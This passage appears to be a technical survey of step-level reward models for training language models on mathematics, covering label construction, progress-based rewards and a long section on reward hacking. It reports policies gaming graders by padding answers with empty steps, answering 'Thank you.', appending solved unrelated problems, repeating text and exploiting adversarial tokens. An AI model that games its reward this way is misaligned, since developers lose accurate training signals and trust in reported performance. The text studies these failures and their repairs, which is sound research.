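Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the completer, which sometimes reaches the right answer from a wrong step and sometimes fails from a right one. The scores on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard problems, suggest that the second mistake was serious. The grader trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions there, compared with 97.1% for the grader trained on the judge's labels. A completer that often fails from sound steps would produce labels that train a grader to reject sound solutions. The *Math-Shepherd* grader instead accepted 93.8% of the sound solutions but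 located the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

In the best-of-eight test, the grader trained on the new rollout labels came first, and the one trained on human labels fell to third. The differences are small, and all four graders did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Still, the ranking changed for a good reason. The test counts an answer with faulty reasoning as a success if its final result is right, so a strict grader loses points for rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues also found that, among ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, the grader trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in an average of 3.8%, compared with 38.2% for the grader trained on human labels.

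The best way to combine step scores also shows what each grader had learned. With human or judge labels, multiplying all the step scores or taking the lowest worked well. With rollout labels, using only the last score worked better. This makes sense if the scores are values, since each already estimates the whole answer's chance of success. Multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, so an answer with four sound steps, each valued at 0.5, would score 0.06.

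### Cleaning the labels

Zhang and colleagues improved the rollout labels by keeping only solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a grader trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final model, with 7 billion weights, was trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in the best-of-eight test.

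After filtering, hard labels were much better than soft ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring two or more successful continuations to label a step correct, and results got worse as they raised that threshold. Both findings suggest that many correct steps have values well below 1, so a grader trained to treat low values as errors learns to reject correct steps.

The filter depends on a large judge model. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried to clean the labels without one. It first compared the rollout labels of four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from questions the completer could rarely solve. Labels that placed it too late came from completers repairing mistakes, and in the stronger completers these were concentrated among questions they usually solved.

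Ding and colleagues responded with three changes:

- They estimated how often the completer solves each question from scratch and kept only the questions on which it does well.
- They used soft labels for the two steps before the apparent error, where the real error often lies, and hard labels elsewhere.
- They divided each soft label by the completer's success rate on the bare question, with an upper limit of 1, so that a weak completer doesn't make sound steps look bad.

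With 197,000 solutions, their grader scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on human labels. The abstract reports an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained base model prompted to act as a judge, so the difference includes everything the grader learned from the labels. On OlympiadBench, the grader trained on human labels scored clearly higher, 50.7 to 45.9. Selecting questions that the completer can solve may help explain this, because it leaves few very hard problems in the training data.

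Sun and colleagues also compare the success rate after a step with the rate from the question alone, and they mark the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. If the completer solves a question 80% of the time from the start but only 30% of the time after a given step, this rule marks the step wrong, whereas its hard label would almost always be "correct". *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on sampling noise. It uses about 20 continuations for steps with values near 0.5 and about 7 for steps close to certain success or failure. This puts more samples where the variance is highest, but it doesn't make a step's value a better measure of its correctness.

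### Labels based on progress

The hard label does not depend on the chance of success before the step. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two steps that both get a label of 1, although one raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and the other lowers it from 60% to 55%.

They used reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and compared three kinds of label, each computed from 16 continuations. The first was the ordinary hard label. The second combined value with progress. The third divided the value after the step by the value before it and required the ratio to exceed a threshold. The table gives ProcessBench averages, including for a standard grader that gives a verdict without reasoning.

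| Grader | Hard label | Value and progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge, 7B | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| Reasoning judge, 1.5B | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| Standard grader, 7B | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |

Taking progress into account helped the larger reasoning judge by seven or eight points but made no consistent difference to the others. A fall in value is probably a better sign of a new error than a low value, although only a capable judge seems to benefit from using it. The ratio label also tolerates small losses. At the threshold of 0.8 that Xiong and colleagues mention using, the fall from 60% to 55% still passes.

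### Whose continuations count

The sound step in the necklace problem has no value for a policy that can't finish the calculation, but it might have a high value for a stronger one. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate policy, which they call the prover. In training, the reward for a step combines its value under the policy being trained, π, with its progress under the prover, μ:

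$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ is the value after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is progress under the prover, and α sets the weight of the progress term.

A very strong prover is a poor choice. It can solve the problem whether the last step was an insight, a restatement or a mistake, so its chance of success hardly changes and progress is close to zero at every step. Progress is also close to zero with a very weak prover, because it fails from every step.

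Setlur and colleagues make provers of different strengths from one policy by varying the number of attempts $K$ it gets and counting a success if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the best of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. The following table applies this formula to three steps.

| Chance of success for one attempt | Progress, K = 1 | Progress, K = 4 | Progress, K = 32 |
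|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| From 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| From 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The best prover strength depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. Extra attempts increase the measured benefit of a useful step on a hard problem and reduce it on an easy one. By the same formula, the hard label in *Math-Shepherd* is, on average, the value under a prover with eight attempts, so almost any step gets a 1 on questions that the completer usually solves.

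A good prover must also agree with the policy to some extent about which steps help. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for a small learning rate γ and exact values, one idealised update improves the policy by at least an amount proportional to

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is large when the prover's scores clearly distinguish between the steps that the policy might take. The second is negative when the prover gives high scores to steps that reduce the policy's own chances of success. Under this formula, the prover does not have to be the better model.

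In a toy task, a policy had to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five. Only provers of intermediate strength helped, and with a good one the policy needed about a tenth as many samples as with the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used progress to guide language models' search for answers. A prover given 4 attempts worked better than one given 2 or 32, and for a policy with 27 billion weights, a prover with 9 billion worked better than the 27-billion model itself.

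For reinforcement learning, networks called process advantage verifiers (PAVs) were trained to predict the prover's progress. The training data contained more than 300,000 prefixes, with 20 continuations for each. The policies were Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and the smaller model was the best prover for both. Both provers fell behind the policies after a few updates, but the fixed verifier continued to help.

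Compared with training on outcome reward models, the verifiers made learning 5 to 6 times more sample-efficient and raised accuracy by over 6%, according to the abstract. The results section gives the accuracy gain as over 7%. The 2-billion-parameter model was also more likely to find at least one right answer in up to 128 attempts at a question. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a step that makes progress earns credit even when the rest of the answer fails.

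A process advantage verifier is still a learned grader, and it makes errors. Setlur and colleagues suggest avoiding these errors by sampling from the prover during training, but they didn't test this. VinePPO does sample during training, but from the policy itself, and adding progress measured under the policy to the reward doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient. Setlur and colleagues conclude that VinePPO should gain much less than a method with a separate prover. However, their proof and toy task assume nearly exact advantages, so they don't account for the main benefit claimed for VinePPO, which is that its estimates are more accurate than a critic's.

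## How learned step graders are exploited in training, and the repairs

Training against a learned step grader can work. The *Math-Shepherd* grader raised a policy's accuracy, and the process advantage verifiers of Setlur and colleagues stayed useful after the policies became stronger than the provers. In other runs, the policy learned to score highly without solving problems, sometimes within 25 updates. Much depends on how accurately the grader scores text unlike its training data, and on how the training method combines many step scores into one reward.

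### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers first measured over-optimisation in graders that score whole answers. Measuring it requires the true quality of thousands of answers, which is expensive to get from human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion weights as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on pairs of answers ranked by the larger model, and then trained policies against the smaller models.

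The smaller model's score kept rising during training. The true score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the true score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the grader. The peak comes at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. At $e$ times that distance, which is 7.4 times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone. The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

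Larger graders had a smaller $\beta$, so the true score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

Simple random error in the grader can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average are then 1 point better on average, and answers that score 4 points above average are 2 points better. True quality rises half as fast as the grader's score, but it never drops. Leo Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other form. One possibility is that the grader overrates certain kinds of text and training moves the policy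 towards them.

Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not change the true score at any given distance. Leo Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the grader's training data. In their model, the true qualities of answers vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy that knows only the results of $M$ comparisons can gain at most

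$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With $p=1$ and $\sigma=1$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of 3.9 and a million allow 5.4. Moving the policy further than the data support can't raise the limit, and it risks over-optimisation. The model makes the simplifying assumption that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the data. Still, a curve of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with graders of 0.6 to 4 billion weights.

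All of this applies to graders that assign one score per answer, but step graders assign many, which gives the policy another way to raise its reward.

### Padding

Jiaxuan Gao, Shusheng Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics questions. They trained the step grader with the *Math-Shepherd* method, using hard labels from eight continuations per step. The reward for each answer was the outcome checker's score plus the sum of the step grader's scores.

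The table gives percent accuracy on MATH when the model always outputs its most probable token and when it samples. Clip and Delta are the repairs described below.

| Reward | Most probable tokens | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome checker alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With a learned outcome grader | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| With the step grader, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
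| With normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Adding the step grader cut accuracy to 11.16%, less than half of what the model had before any training. That figure is from the first of five epochs, because performance got worse afterwards. Normalising the scores, as in *DeepSeekMath*, only delayed the decline. The learned outcome grader neither helped nor hurt, presumably because it estimates what the checker already measures.

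For example, when asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Establish formula.", which scored 0.98 and 0.96, without finding a pattern or a formula. Later steps were only single words and an emoji. The total reward was 146.42, while a correct final answer was worth 5 in these runs. Each step can score at most 1, so the answer must have had well over a hundred steps.

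The high scores at the top of that answer come from the hard labels, which mark almost any step correct when the completer can usually solve the problem. Further down, the grader gave "Step ready." only 0.12, which rates the step as almost certainly bad. But because 0.12 is above zero, a policy still gets more reward by writing the step than by stopping.

### Clip and Delta

Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues repaired the reward without changing the grader. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero:

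$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\ 0).$$

Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps cost something, so writing more steps can't increase the reward. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. For an answer of $K$ steps,

$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases}r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1,\\ r_{K-1} & k=K-1,\\ 0 & k=K.\end{cases}$$

Adding up the differences between consecutive step scores, from any step before the last to the end of the answer, gives that step's own score because the scores in between cancel. The last step's reward depends only on the outcome checker.

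Suppose an answer has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the policy inserts six empty steps before the last one. The table shows the total step reward for $\eta = 0.8$.

| Answer | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| With six empty steps scoring 0.9 each | 8.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| With six empty steps scoring 0.2 each | 4.7 | −3.6 | 0.9 |

More familiar remedies did less well on answers that Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues had padded by hand. An answer that repeated its last sentence could still get a higher reward than the original when the total reward was divided by the number of steps or reduced by a fixed penalty for each step.

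Delta credits each step with its own score, so it differs from a reward for progress, though it resembles one. An empty step scored 0.98 still gets more credit than a risky but useful step scored 0.7. Delta therefore removes the extra reward for writing many empty steps but leaves some preference for safe ones.

With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.44%, compared with 30.58% for the outcome checker alone. The difference is 43 questions out of 5,000, and each score has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so this comparison by itself is weak evidence. It is more convincing that all six models the researchers trained gave more accurate sampled answers to MATH with the repaired step reward, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Adding a repaired grader to the outcome checker therefore seems to improve accuracy slightly.

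### Scoring an answer by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. When developers use a step grader to choose among finished answers, they usually judge each answer by its lowest step score. In training, the same developers add the scores up. The method of Cheng and colleagues, called PURE, uses the lowest score in training as well. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

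$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w,\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get nothing. In practice PURE uses a smooth version. It multiplies every score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The lowest scores get the largest weights, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero the whole weight falls on the worst step.

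The paper gives the step credits for a real answer in which the policy tried to rotate a complex number and got it wrong. Steps 1 to 3 are a plan, and the rest are the attempted solution. The scores in the table are calculated from these credits, with $T=1$ in the last column.

| Step | Grader's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the smoothed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
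| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The grader correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores here. But summing the scores makes the planning steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including the correct ones, so the policy learns to plan rather than solve the problem. The smoothed minimum lowers the probability of all nine steps, with the largest drop at the first mistake.

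Cheng and colleagues trained their grader on the human labels in PRM800K and used it on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the worst-step rule and the same grader, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Around step 270, the grader's reward shot up while the share of correct answers fell sharply, as eventually happened in every run that relied on the grader alone.

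In the mixed runs, a tenth of the problems also had an outcome reward based on the true answer. With the worst-step rule, this kept training stable. Runs that summed the step scores collapsed at step 25 with or without the outcome reward. The table shows the five-benchmark average in percent for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Starting model | Before training | Step grader only | Outcome checker on all problems | Step grader, checker on a tenth |
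|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The mixture did best each time, and the runs with a grader needed only about 30% as many steps as the outcome checker alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. The mixed model's average of 53.3% is less impressive than it looks, because its lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test of 40 questions, on which it scored 82.5% and the other two trained models 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three models averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The grader-only run also eventually collapsed, which its reported score doesn't show because it comes from the best checkpoint. A developer can avoid that collapse only by having some true answers to test against.

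### Three ways to score well without solving anything

Cheng and colleagues sorted the failures they saw into three kinds, including the planning habit in the example above. In a trigonometry problem, a policy trained on summed scores listed seven steps, each explaining which identity to use, but never calculated anything.

Another policy stopped dividing its answers into steps. The software treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy wrote long solutions without blank lines, and the grader scored each one as a single step. The cause was an early version of the baseline, which subtracted the other answers' average step score once for every step and so penalised answers with many steps even when their total score was the same. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum answer length, which is the same for all answers.

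The most common failure in the grader-only runs was an answer with no mathematics in it, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty string. This type of grader scores each sentence using only the text up to that point, so "Thank you." can score well because it contains no error and might precede a perfect solution. The worst-step rule, which replaced a sum that had rewarded long answers, favoured stopping early because each further step can lower the minimum score but never raise it.

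### Repetitive answers that passed the check

Including ground-truth answers did not prevent collapse in every run. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture but doubled the weight of the step scores, and accuracy and reward collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, long, repetitive answers were common only among incorrect ones. At step 361, some of them reached the correct result and passed the outcome checker. Within five updates, the policy was repeating itself in both correct and incorrect answers.

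Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding these answers caused the collapse. They used a program to detect repeated strings and gave answers containing them a reward of zero, but training still collapsed. They think the policy switched to repeating the same content in different words, which the program couldn't detect. That may be right, but the remedy could also have failed because the repetition was a symptom of a run that was already breaking down.

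Repetition has also earned undeserved reward from graders of other kinds of text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques and rewarding it for matching critiques written by people. When the reward depended on how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised superfluous points worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

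### Graders that explain their verdicts

A grader that writes out its reasoning might be harder to fool. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one with 14 billion weights. It comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no on the whole answer. To produce the training labels, a larger model checked every solution 16 times without knowing the true answer, and a majority vote decided the label for each step.

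In the main experiment, the only reward for each answer was the grader's final yes-or-no verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training with true answers, and scored higher on all six. So a learned grader can beat an outcome checker, at least for the length of these runs. But the grader's step judgements affected the policy only through the final verdict.

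Even this reward needed strict format rules. Without them, the policy attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, the correct answer to a question about a nine-kilometre walk was 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, added a simple matrix multiplication with its correct result, and received the full reward of 1. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with no text after it.

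Using the step judgements directly brought back the problems with counting. One version of the reward gave 60% of the weight to the verdict $y$ and 40% to the share of steps marked correct:

$$r=0.6\,y+0.4\,\frac{k}{n},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct. An average has an upper limit, unlike a sum, but padding can still push it up. A wrong answer with one bad step in five earns 0.32. If the policy splits its sound steps into 24 trivial ones, the same answer earns 0.384. Step counts did rise steadily during training. On one problem about number bases, the policy needed 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at step 270, with additions spread over several lines. Both solutions are correct, so padding gained nothing in that particular case. The habit had apparently spread to answers where it didn't pay.

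A method called RL-Tango uses a different formula, which divides each step's reward of +1 or −1 by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step answer earns 0.1, while an answer written as one step can earn 1. As a result, the policy put whole solutions inside a single pair of step markers. Rahman and colleagues also tried keeping the verdict's credit only for steps whose own mark agreed with it, so that sound steps in a failed answer were not penalized. This gave the best accuracy of the step-based versions, but without a penalty on the number of steps, answers kept getting longer. The grader then missed most of the errors in them, which left the method almost nothing to correct.

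Rahman and colleagues also dropped the grader and rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of 16 attempts at the same question. For the first 150 training steps, this worked about as well as using the true answers, but then the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Attacks on graders without a sum

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open step graders without adding up their step scores. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate the chance of success. For these, the paper used the last step's score as the score for the whole answer. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first error, so the paper used the lowest step score instead.

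They first edited questions and solutions and recorded how the scores changed. Rewording a solution changed the score by 0.02 or less on average, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question while leaving the solution alone lowered the Qwen score by 0.85 and the larger Skywork model's by 0.45. But deleting the question lowered them by only 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. A grader that gives a solution nearly the same score without the question can hardly be checking whether the solution answers it, which may help explain why off-topic text can score so well.

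Next, they used the grader's gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. Adding 100 such tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used in the search. Many of the tokens were connecting words such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's score moved by less than 0.1, and the Qwen grader's scores didn't rise. Each test used only eight solutions, so the ranking of the graders is tentative.

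Ordinary training, which needs no access to the grader's gradients, also exploited the Qwen grader. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, with the grader's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

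For the Skywork run, the researchers measured how much of the gain in score came from style. On new problems, the policy's answers scored 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. When another model reworded the trained policy's answers without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.472, so wording accounts for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but with accuracy this low, it is unlikely to reflect much better reasoning.

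The experiment shows that a policy can drive both graders' scores close to the maximum without solving the problems. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size and there was no comparison run with true answers, which might also have failed to improve accuracy.

### Separating the grader's errors from the scoring rule

Comparisons that hold the grader fixed show the effect of the rule that turns its step scores into rewards. Cheng and colleagues delayed the collapse from step 25 to about step 270 by using the minimum of the step rewards instead of their sum. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues used Clip and Delta to get a slightly improved policy instead of a ruined one. The attacks by Tiwari and colleagues show that reward hacking can occur without summing.

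Another way to separate the causes is to ask which exploits would still increase the reward if the grader never misjudged whether a step is correct or whether an answer solves the problem.

| Exploit | Reward | Would it still pay with a perfect grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty but harmless steps | Sum of step scores | Yes |
| Planning without solving | Sum of step scores | Yes |
| "Thank you." or one opening sentence | Lowest step score | Yes |
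| Splitting steps into trivial ones | Share of correct steps | Yes, if the answer contains an error |
| The whole solution as one step | Step scores divided by the number of steps | Yes |
| Appending a solved problem | Verdict on the whole answer | No |
| Fluent but wrong reasoning | Estimated chance of success at the last step | No |

Most of these exploits work because the reward counts correct steps, and an answer can consist of correct steps without making progress toward a solution. The grader doesn't have to misjudge anything, since a plan or a greeting contains no false statement. Better training data for the grader would not help, but rewarding progress, or making the outcome reward large enough to outweigh the step scores, might.

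In the last two rows, by contrast, the grader misjudged the text itself, which is the kind of failure behind the curve of Leo Gao and colleagues. A better rule for combining scores does not fix such errors. In practice, the two causes also reinforce each other. Rahman and colleagues found that their grader missed more errors as answers grew longer, so a rule that encouraged long answers also made the grader less accurate.

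### Retraining the grader, or doing without one

If the grader fails on unfamiliar text, an obvious remedy is to keep training it on what the policy now writes. PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards), which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this without any step labels. Its grader is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the score of token $y_t$ compares the grader with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

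$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token. The token scores add up to a score for the whole answer, and training makes this total predict the outcome reward. After each round, the grader learns from the policy's latest answers and their outcome rewards. If padding has inflated the total for wrong answers, the next update pushes it down.

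Retraining in this way requires a true answer for every problem, which removes one advantage of a learned grader. The published comparisons also don't show how much it helps, because the models differ in their training data and settings. Cheng and colleagues list PRIME's model at 48.9% on their five benchmarks and their own run with the outcome checker alone at 48.3%. Rahman and colleagues list the corresponding figures as 43.6% and 43.9% on six benchmarks. RL-Tango also trains its grader alongside the policy. Rahman and colleagues tested its formula with a fixed grader, and the single-step answers they saw might be rarer when the grader can adapt, although a formula that divides by the number of steps would still reward them.

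*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek-AI found such graders useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

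*DeepSeek-R1* bases its claim that learned step graders are "inevitably" exploited on experience, and the passage gives no measurements. It cites a study by Leo Gao and colleagues, which concerns graders of whole answers. Later results from Cheng and colleagues support the claim for runs that rely on a step grader alone, but not for mixed rewards, where a modest number of known correct answers was usually enough to keep training stable. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that its failures don't show that these methods can't work.

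DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models for qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness. It used them only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

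## Does replacing the step grader with rollouts remove what was exploited?

Policies have exploited step graders mainly by writing many acceptable but useless steps, or by writing text that the graders overrated. Crediting each step according to the outcomes of continuations sampled from it should prevent both.

1. No trained network scores the steps, so there are no fixed errors for the policy to find.
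2. The current policy writes the continuations, so the values don't go out of date as it changes.
3. The advantages in an answer add up to the final mark minus the value of the question, so an empty step earns nothing on average.
4. The policy's own advantages leave the direction of the expected gradient unchanged, so training still aims only at the outcome reward.

If all four conditions hold, the policy can gain reward only for what the outcome checker already rewards. The checker may still reward the wrong thing.

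### Fixed errors and passing ones

A learned grader always gives the same text the same score, so if it overrates a phrase, training can keep raising that phrase's probability. The policy doesn't need to find one exact wording. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that inflated the smaller Skywork grader's scores, and measured how high the scores stayed when they varied the strings slightly. The high-scoring region around an optimised string was 2.2 times as large as the one around a random string.

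The error in a rollout estimate depends on which continuations were sampled. A useless step may get +0.2 in one round and −0.2 in the next, and its wording doesn't predict which. Such errors slow training, but the policy can't learn to write steps that reliably get favourable ones.

Fitting a network to rollouts makes the grader exploitable again. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentPRM, a grader that learns from the policy's rollouts to predict success and then ranks pairs of responses for training. When the grader was fitted to 10,000 rollouts, the score it gave on validation data kept rising while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell. The developers also trained several graders on different parts of the data to see whether these would expose the problem, but all their scores rose. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining graders with different weaknesses,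 but graders trained on parts of one dataset probably have too many weaknesses in common.

The AgentPRM developers had no reliable way to detect over-optimisation without measuring the success rate. Counting successful rollouts measures that rate in every round, at least as the outcome checker defines success. But the AgentPRM result concerns a fitted grader, so it is only indirect evidence of how raw counts would have performed in the same training.

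### Keeping the values current

VinePPO makes 16 updates between rounds of sampling, and SPO-tree uses each tree for eight rounds, so their values are often slightly out of date. This delay is limited, whereas a fixed grader becomes more out of date as the policy changes.

Step scores can be kept up to date without rollouts from every step. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present PRIME, a method that updates its grader during training using only four answers per question. Compared with training on outcome rewards alone, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples and performed 6.9% better on hard mathematics problems. They found that updating the grader during training was essential to this result. They also estimate that sampling continuations from each step takes about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole answers.

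This is a serious objection to spending compute on sampling, but retraining involves a delay that rollouts avoid. Retraining corrects the grader for overrating some text only after the policy has written that text and received a poor mark for it. Until then, the text earns reward, and how much the policy can gain depends on how often developers retrain the grader. AgentPRM's training ran for three iterations, beginning with a grader fitted to rollouts from the starting policy, and its developers gave over-optimisation as one reason for limited gains. Cui and colleagues update the grader after every batch, which leaves the policy much less time to drift.

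### Why padding earns nothing

For an answer of $n$ steps, with $s_0$ the bare question, $s_n$ the finished answer and the mark $R$ in place of $\hat V(s_n)$, the estimates in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)\big]=R-\hat V(s_0).$$

The total credit doesn't depend on the number of steps. If an empty step leaves the policy's chance of success unchanged, the expected estimates before and after it are equal, so its expected credit is zero.

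Suppose the policy solves a question half the time, and a step grader gives 0.9 to every step, including empty ones. The table compares four-step answers with the same answers after the policy inserts ten empty steps. The reward in the middle column is the sum of the step scores plus the mark.

| Answer | Summed step scores plus mark | Total credit from rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 4 steps | 4.6 | +0.5 |
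| Right, 14 steps | 13.6 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, 4 steps | 3.6 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 14 steps | 12.6 | −0.5 |

With summed scores, the padded wrong answer gets 8 points more than the short right one. With rollouts, padding changes neither total.

Noise doesn't build up over the ten steps either. If the value at that point is 0.8 and each prefix has nine continuations, the credit for one empty step has a standard error of 0.19. The total credit for all ten has the same standard error, because the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving only the ones before the first step and after the last.

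The same way of assigning credit discourages stopping early. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a grader trained without labels with a supervised one that uses the same data and type of model. Training against the supervised grader led to empty or nonsensical answers. With the unsupervised grader, reward hacking began much later, at around the hundredth iteration. When the policy was then asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the problem into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, but stopped after that one sentence. If the policy could finish correctly from that sentence 90% of the time, rollouts would give the decision to stop a credit of −0.9.

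A step that looks empty may still change the chance of success. Filler lowers it by using up the token limit, and a remark such as "Let me check that" may raise it by prompting the policy to find an error. Rollouts credit both effects correctly.

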